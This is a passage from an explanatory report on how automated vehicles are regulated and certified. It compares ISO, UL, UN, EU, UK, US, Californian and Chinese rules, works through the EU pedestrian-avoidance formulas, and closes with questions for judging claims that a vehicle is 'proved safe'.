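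ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to components that use AI. It covers a network's safety requirements, how its data is chosen and checked, and monitoring after release. In the example, checking the data includes finding out how many children and wet nights the recordings contain. The document sets no maximum miss rate for pedestrians.

UL 4600 covers the safety case itself. It lists the topics the case must address, and it requires an independent assessment and indicators that show when a claim is no longer true. It does not set an acceptable level of risk or prescribe a method of proof. IEEE 2846, described earlier, supplies the list of assumptions about other road users.

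All of these standards therefore allow formal proof, but none requires it. That is sensible, because a rule that only required "a proof" would encourage companies to prove whatever was easiest. A more useful rule would require developers to list the assumptions behind every proof in a safety case, with a measured failure rate for each.

### The law in late 2026

| Rules | Status | Evidence | Who checks |
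|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Expected to enter into force in January 2027 | Safety case, safety management system, simulation, track and road tests, monitoring in service | National type-approval authority |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Agreed in June 2026, but binding only where a country writes it into its own law | Largely the same | Depends on the country |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, with changes from March 2026 | Safety concept, management system, set scenarios, physical tests, reports from service | Type-approval authority or its technical service |
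| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with full operation planned for the second half of 2027 | Evidence that the car meets statutory safety principles | Government, which authorises each type of vehicle |
| US federal law | No safety rule specific to automated driving | Crash reports | Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA investigates |
| California law | Permit system in operation | Description of the operational design domain and evidence from testing | Department of Motor Vehicles, and the Public Utilities Commission for paid rides |
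| China's GB 44721-2026 | In force from 1 July 2027 | Safety documents and tests | Regulators, before a model goes on sale |

The two UN texts share their technical content but belong to different treaties. More than one-fifth of the countries in the older treaty would have to object by the end of January to stop Regulation 185, according to the United Nations notice. That is unlikely because the June vote was unanimous, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports. A car built under the regulation in one of these countries can be sold in the others without further checks, so one careless authority could approve a car with a weak safety case for sale in dozens of countries.

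Much depends on that authority's judgement. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that manufacturers must show their system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This approach suits a fast-changing technology, but two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

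The drafters are still revising the texts. In autumn 2026 the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no matching assessment, and some assessments had no matching requirement. Japan asked for work on end-to-end systems, whose decisions are hard to trace after a crash. The Netherlands proposed auditing how companies manage AI, partly to avoid approving every updated model again. Such audits would save work, but someone would still have to measure each retrained detector's errors. A guidance document followed in November.

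UK law has almost the same benchmark. Its safety principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers. Neither phrase is defined numerically. Waymo's model driver provides a measurable standard for responding to a surprise, but not for approach speed.

US federal agencies have yet to make their decisions on the UN text. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries in the newer treaty are expected to start the process of adopting the rules, but may decline if they give written reasons. NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and will take comments until July 2027. Until there is a binding rule, a company can launch a robotaxi without showing the federal government any argument that it is safe, as long as the vehicle meets the ordinary car standards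 or has an exemption.

California fills part of the gap because it can refuse a permit or withdraw one, as it did with Cruise. Since July 2026, its police have also been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These notices could reveal dangerous driving near pedestrians before anyone is hurt.

China goes further than the United States. Its standard covers cars that drive themselves under set conditions, with or without a human ready to take over, but not automatic parking (SESEC, *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*). Carmakers must submit descriptions of the system's functions and design, along with a risk analysis (Yicai Global, *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*). IGARR's *China* (2026) describes a version from March that combined an assessment of the safety case with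 conformity tests.

None of these laws requires formal proof for approval. EU law comes closest to mentioning it. It lets manufacturers use mathematical models to check scenarios that are hard to stage, but it does not let simulation replace the required physical tests.

### Pedestrian tests in European law

The EU regulation sets numerical requirements for part of the duty to protect pedestrians. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting anyone in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h (1.4 m/s). This covers the woman walking to the crossing in the first example, but not a jogger moving at 3 m/s. If the car can no longer avoid the jogger, it is allowed to reduce the force of the impact instead.

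For somebody who enters the car's path after being visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the regulation gives a table of times to collision. The car must avoid the person whenever the time exceeds

*v*/(2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2,

where *β* is 6 m/s² of braking, *ρ* is a delay of 0.1 seconds and *τ* is the 0.3 seconds in which the braking builds up. Multiplying by the speed *v* turns this into the familiar stopping distance, *v*²/(2*β*) plus a quarter of a second of travel. At 11 m/s it comes to 12.8 m. The car in the first example needed 17.6 m, so it would fail if somebody stepped out 15 m ahead.

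The regulation applies these times "independently of environmental conditions". Braking at 6 m/s² on level ground needs a friction coefficient of about 0.6, which ice cannot provide. Driving more slowly doesn't help, because the permitted distance shrinks with the speed. Read literally, the rule requires manufacturers to exclude icy roads from the operational design domain.

Under a weaker rule for pedestrians who emerge from behind an obstruction, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A car that slows from 50 to 30 km/h passes. The Waymo car in Santa Monica slowed from 17 to about 6 mph, a reduction of roughly 18 km/h, and would just have failed, although it hit the girl at about 10 km/h, a third of the first car's impact speed. A limit on impact speed would protect children better, because cars that approach slowly would meet it more easily. The regulation requires cars to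 anticipate hidden pedestrians but sets no numerical standard for doing so.

It also leaves a gap in what the car must do after a collision. The car must aim to stop and carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", and may resume normal driving once its own checks confirm a safe state. Cruise designed its car's pull-over as such a manoeuvre, so this wording might not have prevented the dragging. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would help by listing children under the vehicle among the objects that UN safety cases must consider.

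The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets a stricter rule for automated parking. It limits the car to 30 km/h and requires it to avoid all collisions with people in its path in the direction of travel. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" around the car before it starts, behind bends and on ramps. The regulation defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, but the manufacturer specifies it. A system that cannot detect a crawling toddler could therefore pass with a larger dummy, unless the authority asks for a smaller one.

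US federal law has a pedestrian test for ordinary cars. A 2024 NHTSA rule requires automatic emergency braking for pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and set a September 2029 deadline for most new vehicles. Passing the test would show that a car can brake for the dummies used in it, which is useful evidence for one part of a safety case.

The EU also suggests an overall target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. This is ten times lower than the human rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues quote, but 100 times higher than their own target. By the 3/*n* rule, showing from driving alone that a car meets the EU target would take 30 million hours without a death. At 30 mph that is 900 million miles, more than three times what Waymo has driven. Manufacturers may use another measure, but they must also show that risk does not rise in any safety-relevant scenario. Being much safer than human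 drivers on motorways therefore doesn't make up for being less safe than them at crossings.

### What outsiders can check

Waymo has published the methods behind its safety case and many of its results, including the separate pass mark for pedestrians and cyclists in its scenario tests. It has not published the collision counts from those tests, so outsiders can judge how the tests were designed but not how well the car performed.

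An auditor with access to the company can see more than an outsider can. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer holds on to its hazard analysis, which is confidential, but must open it for inspection. The authority spot-checks whether the safety argument is logical, whether the car implements it and whether the tests cover enough scenarios. It can also order its own tests. A certificate for the company's safety management is valid for at most three years.

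Spot checks can reveal a missing sub-claim or a test that nobody ran, but they are much less likely to reveal a miss rate that is wrong by a factor of ten, because the auditor would need recordings and labels that did not come from the manufacturer. The auditor should therefore independently choose and label a sample of vehicle approaches to pedestrians, with enough children and night-time crossings to report results for each separately.

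### Questions for any claim of "proved safe"

1. Which property did the developer prove? "Never at fault" may mean that the car is at rest in every collision, or only that it obeyed RSS.
2. Does the property concern the pedestrian or the car's estimate of her? If it concerns the estimate, the car can satisfy it while hitting somebody it never detected.
3. What is the proof about? It may cover equations of motion, a small monitor or the code in the car. Ask which software version it applies to, and whether anything can overrule the verified part.
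4. What are the assumptions, in numbers? The list should give the pedestrians' top speed, the delay, the braking rate, the perception errors and the treatment of people out of sight. Ask also whether the model still lets the car reach dangerous situations, since a badly placed assumption can make a car without brakes "safe".
5. Who measured each assumption, where and how often did it fail? A limit from dry afternoons on a campus says little about a school gate in the rain.
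6. Can several assumptions fail together? A shared camera, a dark coat or a wet night may defeat the detector and its backup at once.
7. What happens when an assumption fails? A good answer says whether the car would notice, what it would do next, and how often somebody would still be hit.
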